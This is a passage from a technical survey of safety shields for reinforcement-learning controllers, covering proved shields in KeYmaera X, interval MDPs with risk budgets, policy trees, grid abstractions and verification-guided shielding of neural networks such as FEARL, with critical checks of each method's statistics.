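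The aircraft can avoid a sharp manoeuvre if it establishes that the intruder also follows the collision-avoidance rules. Two independent kinds of evidence each wrongly suggest this with probability $10^{-4}$. Relying on either one alone would exceed the allowed risk of $10^{-7}$, but the probability that both are wrong is $10^{-8}$.

When the risk budget was raised to $10^{-1}$ per episode on the smooth tracks, the shielded train crashed 124 times on average during training. It did not crash at the intended budgets, but three runs per task are far too few to confirm a risk of $10^{-7}$, so the evidence for that figure is the proof. The simulated tracks and sensors were also designed to satisfy the shield's assumptions. The absence of crashes therefore shows that the software provides the theorem's guarantee when those assumptions hold, which may not be the case on a real railway.

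The four tasks needed 32 proof obligations, since both train tasks share one set. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them on its own or with trivial hints. An experienced user can prove the other five in under an hour, according to Feng and colleagues, and a laptop rechecks all 32 in about two minutes. The hardest one was showing that each step preserves the slope invariant. At runtime, the shield evaluates short formulas, and even in unoptimised Python it added less than 15% to the training time.

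### What the method costs

The hour spent on the proof doesn't include the time needed to invent the models and invariants. The double estimate of the stopping distance came from someone who understood trains, and a system with different equations needs new ideas. Feng and colleagues accept this difficulty as part of the task because they think a good shield for a rich family of environments typically has to use domain knowledge. In their view, a framework can at least spare its users the error-prone statistics.

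They also argue that the automatic alternatives have other drawbacks. Methods that calculate reachable states during operation cover only a limited time ahead, and methods that divide the state space into cells lose precision and scale badly. Another common approach models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function and its own uncertainty. Its guarantee depends on assumptions that Feng and colleagues call "nearly impossible to validate experimentally", whereas a limit on how steep a railway gets is much easier to check.

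Automation is reducing the need for an expert. *CESAR* (2023) defines the most permissive combination of an invariant and tests like $G$ for a given model, as a target for automatic search. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X. After each failed attempt, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong from the error messages and tried again. It proved all five of the paper's hard case studies, for at most $24 each, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. One of these case studies, a nuclear plant's cooling system, had taken a human expert three days. In a harder test, GPT-5 also had to find the starting conditions and the permitted actions, and it succeeded in four of the five cases. Its mistakes waste time and money but don't make the result unsafe, because KeYmaera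 X rejects a wrong invariant.

KeYmaera X can't detect that an equation misdescribes the real system, so a train may fail to stop in time despite a correct proof if the proof relies on a wrong model of its brakes. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI model wrote correct dL models for 14 of 20 physics problems, taking the best of five attempts at each. The paper also describes a faulty version of a problem about average speed, in which each stage of the journey could last zero seconds, so every answer counted as correct.

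Feng and colleagues state that their shield guarantees nothing in an environment that breaks its assumptions. To combine their probabilistic shields with frameworks that adapt the safety model, Heck and colleagues similarly require a formal guarantee that the model is accurate. Prebet and colleagues found that a written specification and the simulator supplied with it disagreed enough to produce unsafe behaviour in networks trained on the simulator.

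A shield can at least check during operation whether the world still fits the equations. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) tested such checks on recordings from Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. He proved that a simplified vehicle stays close to its planned path, then checked whether the real software met the proof's conditions on 163 simulated routes. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the software met every condition and reached its target in 83.9% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator, and in 77.3% in a more realistic one. It never missed the target when it met every condition. In the remaining stretches, it broke a condition at the start or on the way, so the proof gave no assurance there. Ishii left using the checks to intervene during a drive for future work.

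The method also needs equations for how the state changes. Every formula for the train assumes that the shield can read $x$ and $v$. For a robot that steers by camera, the state is an image, and nobody can write down how a million pixels will change when the robot turns left. Kabra and colleagues (2025) mention deriving formal models from vision and sensor data, but only as a future application.

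## Can settings be merged into a smaller model?

If nobody can write a symbolic proof, a computer can still check all the settings together if the designer merges them into one model. The merged model has one copy of each state, in which each action can behave in any way it does in at least one setting. For example, if a delivery robot skids with probability 5% on a dry floor and 20% on a wet one, the merged model records only that the probability is between 5% and 20%.

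The merged model is an over-approximation, which means it allows every behaviour of every setting and usually some others. Any accident possible in one setting is also possible in the merged model, so a shield that rules out accidents in the merged model rules them out in every setting. But if no shield can keep the merged model safe, each setting may still be safe on its own, because the accident may combine behaviours from different settings.

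### A game against an adversary

If the settings differ in their transition probabilities, the merged model is a robust MDP, which has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state for each state $s$ and action $a$. In an interval MDP, this set is defined by a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each next state. The designer can get these bounds by taking the lowest and highest values over all settings. The merged model then has as many states as a single setting, however many settings are merged.

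To find out how dangerous a robust MDP can be, we treat it as a game. The agent picks an action, an adversary picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and chance picks the next state from that distribution. Let $U$ be the set of failure states and let $\beta(s)$ be an estimate of the failure probability from state $s$ when the agent plays as safely as it can and the adversary does its worst. The robust Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ turns one estimate into another by looking one step ahead:

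$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U \\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{a}\ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to compute. Suppose an action can lead to a crash with probability 0.05 to 0.2, to a narrow passage with probability 0.1 to 0.4, and to open floor with probability 0.4 to 0.85. The risk is 1 after a crash, 0.3 in the passage and 0 on open floor. The adversary first gives every outcome its lower bound, for a total of 0.55. It then assigns the remaining 0.45 to the worst outcomes first, raising the probability of a crash to 0.2 and of the passage to 0.4. The risk of the action is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32.

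Applying the operator repeatedly from $\beta = 0$ approaches the true worst-case risk from below, so stopping early could give a value that is too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by requiring $\mathcal{B}\beta \leq \beta$ in every state. Any $\beta$ that meets this condition is at least as high as the true risk.

### A shield with a risk budget

A shield that allowed every action with a small enough risk would not keep the total risk small, because the controller could take many such actions in a row. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore keeps a budget $y$, the failure probability that is still permissible from the current state onwards. It starts at the overall limit $p$. At each step the agent proposes an action together with a budget $v(s')$ for each possible next state, which must be at least $\beta(s')$. The shield accepts the proposal if

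$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \leq y$$

If the agent chooses between actions at random, the left-hand side is the average over those actions.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a robot can take a series of shortcuts. Each one leads to a crash with a probability of at most 0.04, and the risk afterwards is 0.02 if the robot behaves as safely as possible. The first shortcut uses 0.04 and leaves a budget of (0.1 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.0625. The shield also allows a second, because the budget it leaves, 0.023, is still above 0.02. The shield blocks the third, because 0.04 alone is more than the remaining budget.

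By the first theorem, the shield is sound and always leaves the agent a permitted choice. The agent can always take the safest action and assign exactly $\beta(s')$ to each next state $s'$. This requires $(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s)$, which is at most $\beta(s)$ and therefore at most $y$.

The second theorem concerns permissiveness. If $\beta$ is exact, the agent can do as well behind the shield as under any policy that is safe in the robust MDP. If $\beta$ is up to $d$ too high, and $\beta_0$ is its value in the starting state, the loss in total reward is at most $2B\varepsilon$, where $B$ bounds the size of the total reward and

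$$\varepsilon = \frac{d}{d + p - \beta_0}$$

With $d = 0.001$ and $p - \beta_0 = 0.05$, the loss is at most 4% of $B$. The shield can be this permissive because the agent commits in advance to how it will divide the risk. Heck and colleagues proved that soundness and full permissiveness conflict for shields that get no such commitment.

A simpler shield has a fixed list of allowed actions for each state, which must be safe even if the controller always picks the riskiest action on it. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) uses integer programming to find the lists that allow the most actions in total, for models with hundreds of thousands of states. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) also removes unsafe actions from an interval MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider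 that shield sound but overly conservative.

### Intervals from samples

The intervals can also represent uncertainty about a single setting. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the true probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available. They try every action in every state many times, count the outcomes, and use the counts to calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals. Each interval misses the true probability with a chance of at most $\tau$. If the model has $\psi$ transitions, the probability that every interval contains its true value is at least $1 - \psi\tau$, and when they all do, the shield is sound for the real system. This confidence applies only to the setting that produced the samples, whereas a guarantee from randomly drawn settings applies to most of Θ.

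The intervals shrink slowly. If 1,000 trials of an action produce no crash and $\tau$ is one in a million, the interval for a crash still extends to 1.4%. After 20,000 trials it extends to 0.07%. No number of trials can prove that a crash is impossible, so the method needs prior knowledge. The designer must know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability that every real transition exceeds. In the second case, enough trials can show that no other outcome is possible beyond those already seen.

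Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, using two versions of each. In one grid world, a robot that steps on a bomb has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. A 22-state automaton tracks this rule, which raises the number of states from 225 to 4,950. In Pacman, the remaining coins can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ ways on the map's 28 free cells, but the shield ignores them because they don't affect safety. It tracks only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states.

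With few samples, the robust shields were cautious and earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Their measured safety stayed above the required level throughout. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

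Each result rests on 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. That is enough to reveal the rival shield's failures, but not to confirm a limit of 1%, since a shield that failed in 3% of episodes would still have about a one in four chance of completing all 45 without a failure. The sampling also takes a lot of simulation. At 20,000 samples per action in each state, the grid world with 225 states and five actions takes 22.5 million simulated steps, and these have to include the dangerous actions.

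### The cost of letting the adversary switch

A setting stays fixed during a run, but the adversary in a robust MDP can choose again at every step. Suppose a robot has to take two steps. In setting A, the first step fails with probability 0.2 and the second is safe. In setting B, the first step is safe and the second fails with probability 0.2. Whichever setting is the real one, the robot fails with probability 0.2. In the merged model, the failure probability lies between 0 and 0.2 at both steps, so the adversary can use A for the first step and B for the second. The risk is then

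$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.36$$

With a limit of 0.25, the merged model would lead the designer to reject a robot that is acceptable in both settings. The error grows with the length of the run. With ten steps and ten settings, where each setting has a different dangerous step, the true risk is still 0.2, but the merged model gives 0.89.

The error disappears if one setting is the most dangerous in every state and for every action, because the adversary then has no reason to switch. If the floor can change from one step to the next, 0.36 is the right answer. Otherwise, we accept the error to keep the computation fast. The robust Bellman operator works one state at a time because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, a property called rectangularity. Without this property, computing the best policy is NP-hard in general, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues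 note.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies models without this error. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state. In the multi-environment version, the environment is one of several candidates and stays fixed, and observations gradually rule out the candidates that don't fit. But this brings back the hard problem of finding one policy for several fixed environments.

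Adding the setting to the model as a "virtual state" would also stop the adversary from switching settings, but it wouldn't save any work. Grouping settings is a compromise that works as long as the adversary gains little by switching within a group.

### Splitting a family of settings

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find such groups automatically. The method starts from a family of MDPs with the same states and actions. In one example, each MDP describes a room with a chair in one of 12 places. A robot has to bring coffee to a desk without hitting the chair, and each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 9%. The aim is to find, for every chair position, a policy that succeeds with probability at least 99%, or to show that none exists.

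The algorithm first solves a game for the whole family. At each step, Player 1 picks an action and Player 2 picks the member of the family in which to execute it. If Player 1 can reach the required probability, its policy works for every member, since Player 2 could always pick the same one. If Player 1 can't, the result is inconclusive, because Player 2 may have succeeded only by switching members, for example by moving the chair into the robot's way after seeing its route.

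The next check lets one player make both choices in the robot's favour. If the result still isn't good enough, no member has a good enough policy, and the algorithm discards the whole family. Otherwise it looks for two states in which Player 2 chose different members, puts those members into different halves, and starts again with each half. In the example with A and B, the game gives a risk of 0.36 because Player 2 uses A first and B second. After the algorithm separates A and B, each half has a risk of 0.2.

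The result is a policy tree. Each leaf holds a group of settings with either one policy that works for all of them or a proof that no policy works for any of them. For the coffee robot, one leaf pairs the rooms that have a chair on the right with a policy that follows the left wall. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy reaches 99%. A final step combines policies that never disagree in a state both can reach.

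The method can handle huge families because most actions do the same thing in most members. For example, a chair matters only when the robot moves onto its square. The merged model for one family of about 400 million obstacle layouts has only about 1,000 states and 2,000 actions. The table shows some of the results. For the three largest families, Andriushchenko and colleagues extrapolated the time needed to check the members one by one.

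| Family | Settings (approx.) | Time | Policies | Speed-up over one-by-one checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, large | 400 million | 275 s | 2,672 | 1,166 |
| Dodge | 94 million | 1,453 s | 246 | 1,129 |
| Rover | 20 million | 728 s | 69 | 52 |
| Obstacles, smaller | 2 million | 6 s | 98 | 282 |
| Virus | 70,000 | 413 s | 515 | 0.7 |
| Desks in unknown places | 7,000 | 108 s | 2,238 | 0.2 |

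In the Dodge family, one-by-one checking covered only 3.7% of the members in 24 hours. The method fails in the last row, where a robot has to visit four desks. A single policy, driving over every square of the room, works for every arrangement. Solving the game doesn't find this policy, because Player 2 can keep moving a desk away from the robot as long as a group has two members. The algorithm therefore had to split almost every group and needed about twice as many checks as there were settings.

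The policies in a policy tree could serve as a shield's fallbacks, but the system would have to know its setting to find the right leaf, as the coffee robot does by scanning the room when it enters. The designer would also have to check that the fallback still works after the controller has strayed from its route. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered a method closer to a shield, which would compute all the good policies for each member and keep those that work for every member. Preliminary tests showed that this takes too much computation.

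Later work looks for one policy for an entire family when the system can't tell which member it is in. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025), a verifier finds the member in which the current policy does worst, an optimiser improves the policy for that member, and the two steps repeat. The member stays fixed during each evaluation, so no adversary can switch between members. The method scaled to more than a hundred thousand environments. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies deep reinforcement learning to the same problem. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives exact and approximate algorithms for finite lists of models, such as models from experts who disagree. All three papers look for a single good policy, so a shield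 built on their results would still need a rule for when to let the controller depart from that policy.

### Merging nearby states into cells

Positions, speeds and many settings are continuous, so there are infinitely many values to merge. The usual approach divides the space into a grid and treats each cell as one state. A cell can also cover a range of settings, such as all braking strengths between 3.5 and 4 m/s². It then represents every value in that range, whereas testing single values leaves the values in between unchecked.

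In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) let an action lead from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ if it can take some state in $C$ to some state in $C'$. They then delete unsafe cells just as one would delete unsafe states from a finite model, and prove that the resulting shield is sound for the continuous system.

Large cells can make a safe system look unsafe. Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² and the shield acts every 0.1 seconds, so each braking step reduces the speed by 0.4 m/s. One cell contains all speeds from 19 to 20 m/s. A car at 19.9 m/s slows to 19.5, which is in the same cell. The merged model records only the cell, so it allows the next step to start from 19.9 again. In this model, the car can brake forever without slowing down, and no distance to the barrier is safe. This is the switching adversary again, except that it switches speeds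 instead of settings. If the cells are at most 0.4 m/s wide, every braking step moves the car to a slower cell.

Finding all the moves between cells is harder. For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, no algorithm can always do this exactly. Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways to approximate the moves, using a bouncing ball that a player must hit to keep it moving. The first uses JuliaReach, a program that computes a region certain to contain every state the ball can reach. It may add moves that can't happen, but it never misses a possible one, so the shield is sound. With 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours. A coarser time step cut that to about 24 hours, but the result was so pessimistic that even the starting state counted as unsafe.

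The second way simulates the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where it ends up. With four points per dimension, this took 19 minutes. But a simulation can miss a move that starts between the points. The merged model then allows too few moves instead of too many, so the soundness theorem no longer applies.

How much this matters depends on the number of points. On a grid with 900,000 cells, two points per dimension gave a shield that let the ball come to rest in a test. With four points, there were no failures in a million episodes. Brorholt and colleagues used a controller that acted at random in these tests, because a trained one might avoid danger by itself without testing the shield. Even so, the result is a statistic about one controller. Another could steer more often into a gap that the samples missed, so the sampled shield is no longer guaranteed to work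 for every controller.

A voltage converter in the same paper shows how a grid that is too pessimistic and sampling that is too optimistic can hide each other's errors. On a coarse grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that never failed in the tests. With three or four points, the starting state counted as unsafe and there was no shield. Extra points can only add moves, so the first shield, though it happened to work, existed only because the simulations had missed some moves.

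*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the later tool, which accepts a wider range of models but gives slightly less assurance. The earlier method treated random effects as extra dimensions and covered them evenly, or used their worst value. The later tool samples them at random, so it can miss rare outcomes. None of its shields failed in 10,000 test runs, but for the ball, a failure rate of about 0.05% is still possible.

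Reed and Lahijanian instead keep the guarantee by bounding the probabilities of moving between cells. They learn an unknown system's motion from data and build an interval MDP over the cells, with intervals wide enough to account for the learning error, the noise and the size of the cells. A policy that is safe under the worst probabilities in these intervals is also safe in the continuous system, with a stated probability. They applied the method to a spacecraft model with six state variables. Their learning method extends Gaussian processes, so it also relies on the kind of hard-to-check assumptions that Feng and colleagues object to.

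### Recovering precision by refinement

If a merged model is too pessimistic, the designer can split some of the merged states and try again. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) describes how to choose which states to split. A program starts with a coarse model and checks whether it is safe. If it isn't, the program extracts a counterexample, a small piece of the model that breaks the safety limit, and checks whether the original system can behave this way. If it can, the original system is unsafe. If it can't, the counterexample shows which states should not have been merged, and the program separates them.

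In a model without probabilities, a counterexample can be a single path to failure. With probabilities, the risk may be spread over many paths and loops, so Chadha and Viswanathan use a small MDP as the counterexample. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

Refining a whole grid takes a lot of computation. Halving the width of the ball's cells quadrupled their number and raised the time for four sample points per dimension from 2 minutes to 19. Choosing better coordinates can help more than shrinking the cells. *Uppaal Coshy* first used 1.43 million cells for the ball's height and speed, which took 218 seconds. When it replaced height with energy, it needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds. Energy works well because it stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the states in a cell don't drift into different energy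 bands between hits and bounces.

The tool can also merge cells after it has computed the shield, which reduces the 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions. This loses no precision, since it only joins neighbouring cells in which the shield allows the same actions. Merging makes the finished shield small enough for an embedded computer but doesn't make it faster to compute.

In the worst case, refinement separates all the settings and checks them one by one. But it can be useful even if it doesn't finish, because once a branch of a policy tree has a policy, the proof for that group of settings is complete, whatever happens in the other branches. A designer who runs out of time can deploy the system in those settings and keep it out of the rest.

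## Can a verifier clear most of a network's input space in advance?

A designer can divide a neural network's inputs into regions in a similar way. A verifier proves that the network chooses safe actions in as many regions as possible, and the shield runs only in the others.

One such proof can cover many settings, because the network's output depends only on its inputs, and different settings can produce the same inputs. Suppose a robot senses the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. Its network receives four numbers however many obstacles there are, so checking every combination of four distances covers all $10^{30}$ layouts of a 10 by 10 floor.

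### Searching for a forbidden output

A verification query consists of a network $N$, a precondition $P$ that says which inputs matter, and a postcondition $Q$ that describes the forbidden outputs. The verifier searches for a counterexample:

$$\text{an input } x \text{ with } P(x) \text{ and } Q(N(x))$$

If it proves that none exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that satisfies $P$.

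In 2024, Corsi and colleagues used such queries for Particle World, a task in which an agent crosses an arena with obstacles. The network's eight inputs are four distances to obstacles, the agent's position and the target's position. Its four outputs stand for right, left, up and down. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, by 0.055 times that output. If the outputs are 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, it moves up by 0.044. This is a counterexample if the nearest obstacle above is closer than 0.044.

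Exact solvers such as Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, search through the combinations of active and inactive units. Other verifiers calculate bounds on the output. Suppose a small network computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1, and $y$ must stay above 0.25. The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2, which proves nothing. If the verifier splits the range of $x$ in half, the same calculation gives 0.5 to 1.5 for each half, which proves the property. Linear bound propagation doesn't need the split here. It keeps track of how each unit depends on $x$, so it subtracts $x$ from $x+1$ and gets exactly 1.

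α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with splitting, won the latest annual contest for these tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Marabou did not take part. The benchmarks include large image networks, but a typical query about an image classifier covers only small changes to one picture. Clearing most of an input space is a much bigger task. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers, so the answer can depend on the software when an output is extremely close to the limit.

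A precondition can also account for sensor error by including every input within the margin of error of a reading. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) bounds a robot's possible actions in this way. It uses small networks because larger ones take more computation to verify.

### Sampling first, proving second

Corsi and colleagues introduced verification-guided shielding for agents like those mentioned earlier, which had unsafe inputs despite having no collisions in 100 trials. Those were the five best of more than 250 agents trained for Particle World. In another comparison, the same five had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield. An agent that collides in 0.4% of trials has a two in three chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

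An ordinary shield prevented all the collisions and replaced 5% to 11% of the actions. But it checked every action, which multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. To avoid most of these checks, Corsi and colleagues first divide the input space with ε-ProVe, the method from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*.

ε-ProVe tests $n$ random points in a region. If all of them are safe, it labels the region safe, and if all are unsafe, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and tests each half, until it reaches a limit on the number of cuts. If more than 0.5% of a region is unsafe, the chance that all $n$ points miss the unsafe part is less than $0.995^n$. For the usual 3,500 points this is about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$. The chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of regions, and for 10,000 regions it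 is at most 0.024%.

For one network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find safe regions covering 78.5% of the input space. An exact count took hours and found that 79.1% of the space was safe.

Up to 0.5% of a "safe" region may still be unsafe, however, so Marabou checks each of these regions. If it finds a counterexample, the region is counted as unsafe. In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, too many to search quickly at every step, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger regions. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but doesn't make the system less safe.

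For each Particle World agent, ε-ProVe took four to eight minutes and Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. Clustering took at most about four minutes, and computing the shield took under three seconds. The table gives the range over five agents per task.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | 8 | 9 |
| Hidden units | 2 layers of 16 | 2 layers of 32 |
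| Proof by Marabou | yes | no |
| Steps with the shield running | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time, shield always on (no shield = 1) | 31–40 | 4.4–4.8 |
| Computing time, guided shield (no shield = 1) | 13–22 | 1.5–3.6 |

The saving varies widely with how often an agent enters the unsafe regions. The shield in these tests had to evaluate 1,000 formulas, and a simpler one would add less time even without the saving.

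In Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proof step for this task to save time, so the certified regions have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee. The rules also don't cover every collision. The robot's seven lidar rays are 30 degrees apart, which leaves half a metre between neighbouring rays at a distance of one metre. An obstacle can fit in that gap without the network or the shield detecting it. Corsi and colleagues therefore promise only that the robot follows the listed rules. They also typically counted a violation only if the wrong action outscored the others by a given margin, so they could miss cases where a dangerous action scored only slightly higher.

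Retraining the network voids the certified regions, so the verifier then has to start again.

Other tools balance speed and certainty differently. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares several that list a network's unsafe inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. ε-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe inputs in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. PREMAP, which calculates bounds, found 90.8% in 12.8 seconds without errors. On a harder task, PREMAP took 11 minutes to find 79%.

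### A small network behind a large model

Networks with 32 or 64 hidden units can't follow spoken instructions or recognise objects in a picture. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a system called FEARL that divides the work between two networks. A large model, such as one that combines vision and language, summarises the camera image and the instruction in a context vector $z$ of 12 to 128 numbers. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action from $z$ and the readings $s$ of simple safety sensors, such as a lidar.

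The verifier checks only the small network. A typical rule forbids driving forward when the lidar detects something straight ahead within 0.2 m. In general, a rule has the form

$$s \in R \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the chosen action is not in } A_{\text{unsafe}}, \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^{d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the context vector. The last layer of the large model can only output numbers between −1 and 1, so this range includes every vector that the model could ever send. If the rule holds for all of them, it holds for every instruction and every picture, even if the large model misunderstands both. The small network would also keep the certificate if the designer replaced the large model with another that uses the same range.

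Corsi, Kim and Fox tested four versions of FEARL in simulation. In the Playground task, an agent must stay inside a square. The indoor tasks use a wheeled robot with a lidar, and the outdoor task uses a four-legged robot that must stay within a boundary. SmolVLA is an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Sensor + context inputs | Certified volume | Checking time | Success without / with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
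|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 + 64 | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% / 100% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 11 + 12 | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 + 16 | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 3 + 128 | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

No shielded version broke a rule in the tests. Corsi, Kim and Fox call the certified regions "provably safe", but only ε-ProVe certified them, without a proof by Marabou. With 3,500 points per region, they aimed for at most 0.5% unsafe inputs at 99.99% confidence. By the formula above, that confidence holds for up to about 4,200 regions. The limit of 20 successive cuts allows up to a million regions, which would lower the confidence to 97.5%.

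The uncertified part is mostly safe too, at least indoors. The five indoor rules apply only when two or three neighbouring lidar rays all read 0.2 m or less, in less than 1% of the input space. The network can't break a rule anywhere else, so at least 20 of the 21.1 percentage points that ε-ProVe left uncertified are safe. Twenty cuts are probably too few to isolate the dangerous corners of a space with 23 dimensions.

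### From certified volume to behaviour

Three propositions relate the certified volume to the robot's behaviour. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_u$ be the certified and uncertified shares of the input space, and let $\rho$ be the largest unsafe fraction of the certified part. $D$ measures how unevenly the robot visits the space. It is 1 if the robot visits all inputs equally often, and 10 if the inputs it visits most come up ten times as often as they would under equal visiting.

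- The robot breaks a rule in at most $\rho D \mu_c$ of its steps, with the verifier's confidence.
- The robot is in the uncertified part, where the shield is on guard, in at most $D \mu_u$ of its steps.
- Over $T$ steps, the shield lowers the expected total reward by at most $T D \mu_u R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward possible in one episode.

For the custom indoor model, the first bound is 0.39% of steps if $D = 1$. But $D$ can be very large when the input space has many dimensions. If the robot is in a small room where all eleven lidar readings stay below half their maximum, its inputs occupy at most 1/2,048 of the space. $D$ is then at least 2,048, and the bound is above 100%.

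Even at $D = 1$, the third bound is too loose to explain why the shield reduces performance so little, which is what Corsi, Kim and Fox use the proposition for. An indoor episode has up to 500 steps, so the bound allows a loss of up to 105 times the maximum reward, far more than the robot could lose. A larger certified volume didn't mean a smaller drop in performance either. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified volume than the custom model, but its shield replaced nine times as many actions, and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points instead of 2.

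### Eighteen runs on a real robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox also tried FEARL on a real wheeled robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 m, without retraining it. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. In 18 runs without the shield, it also reached its goal 11 times but collided in five runs.

If a robot collides with probability $p$ in each run, it completes 18 runs without a collision with probability $(1-p)^{18}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 15.3%, so at 95% confidence the true collision rate could be as high as about 15%. Comparing these runs with the unshielded ones is more informative about whether the shield helps. If the shield made no difference, the chance that all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs would be only 2.3%.

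The certificate for this robot was weaker than those in simulation. To keep the computation manageable, ε-ProVe used only 100 points per region, and it certified 77.1% of the input space. The stated target was again at most 0.5% unsafe inputs, at 97.6% confidence. But 100 safe points in a region give only 39% confidence that at most 0.5% of it is unsafe. At 97.6% confidence, the bound rises to 3.7%. The stated figures can therefore hold at best for the certified space as a whole, not for each region.

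The certificate also depends on the lidar. The robot's software reduces 1,080 readings to eleven and averages each over several scans. It replaces missing readings with the maximum range of 3 m, so a surface that returns no signal is recorded as open space. Errors in other sensors do less harm. In one run the tracking system reported the wrong position, but the robot still avoided the obstacles because the shield uses only the lidar.

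### Following a rule isn't the same as staying safe

Even a proof that a network follows its rules on every input doesn't show that the system stays safe over time. Suppose the rule for a car is to brake fully when the barrier is 30 m away or less. A verifier could prove that the network always follows this rule, but a car that needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s would still hit the barrier at almost 13 m/s.

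In their survey, Marzari and colleagues call checks of single decisions "step-wise" and checks of whole runs "multi-step". Step-wise tools are more mature. Multi-step tools also need a model of how the environment responds to each action, and their bounds get looser as the run gets longer.

A step-wise check is enough if the rule comes from a proof about whole runs, as when Prebet and colleagues checked their driving networks against a proved invariant. FEARL's rules have no such proof, although they are plausible for slow robots. The indoor robot moves at most 6 cm per step, so a limit of 20 cm gives it about three steps to react to a wall. But the rules forbid all three of the robot's actions when obstacles are close on both sides, because one on the left rules out turning left and driving forward, and one on the right rules out turning right and driving forward.

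### Checking a barrier function

A control barrier function $B$ provides a condition that a verifier can check one state at a time but that guarantees safety over a whole run. Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control, such as the force on the brakes. $B$ must be negative in every failure state, and wherever $B(x) \geq 0$ it must satisfy

$$\nabla B(x) f(x) + \max_u \nabla B(x) g(x) u + \alpha B(x) \geq 0$$

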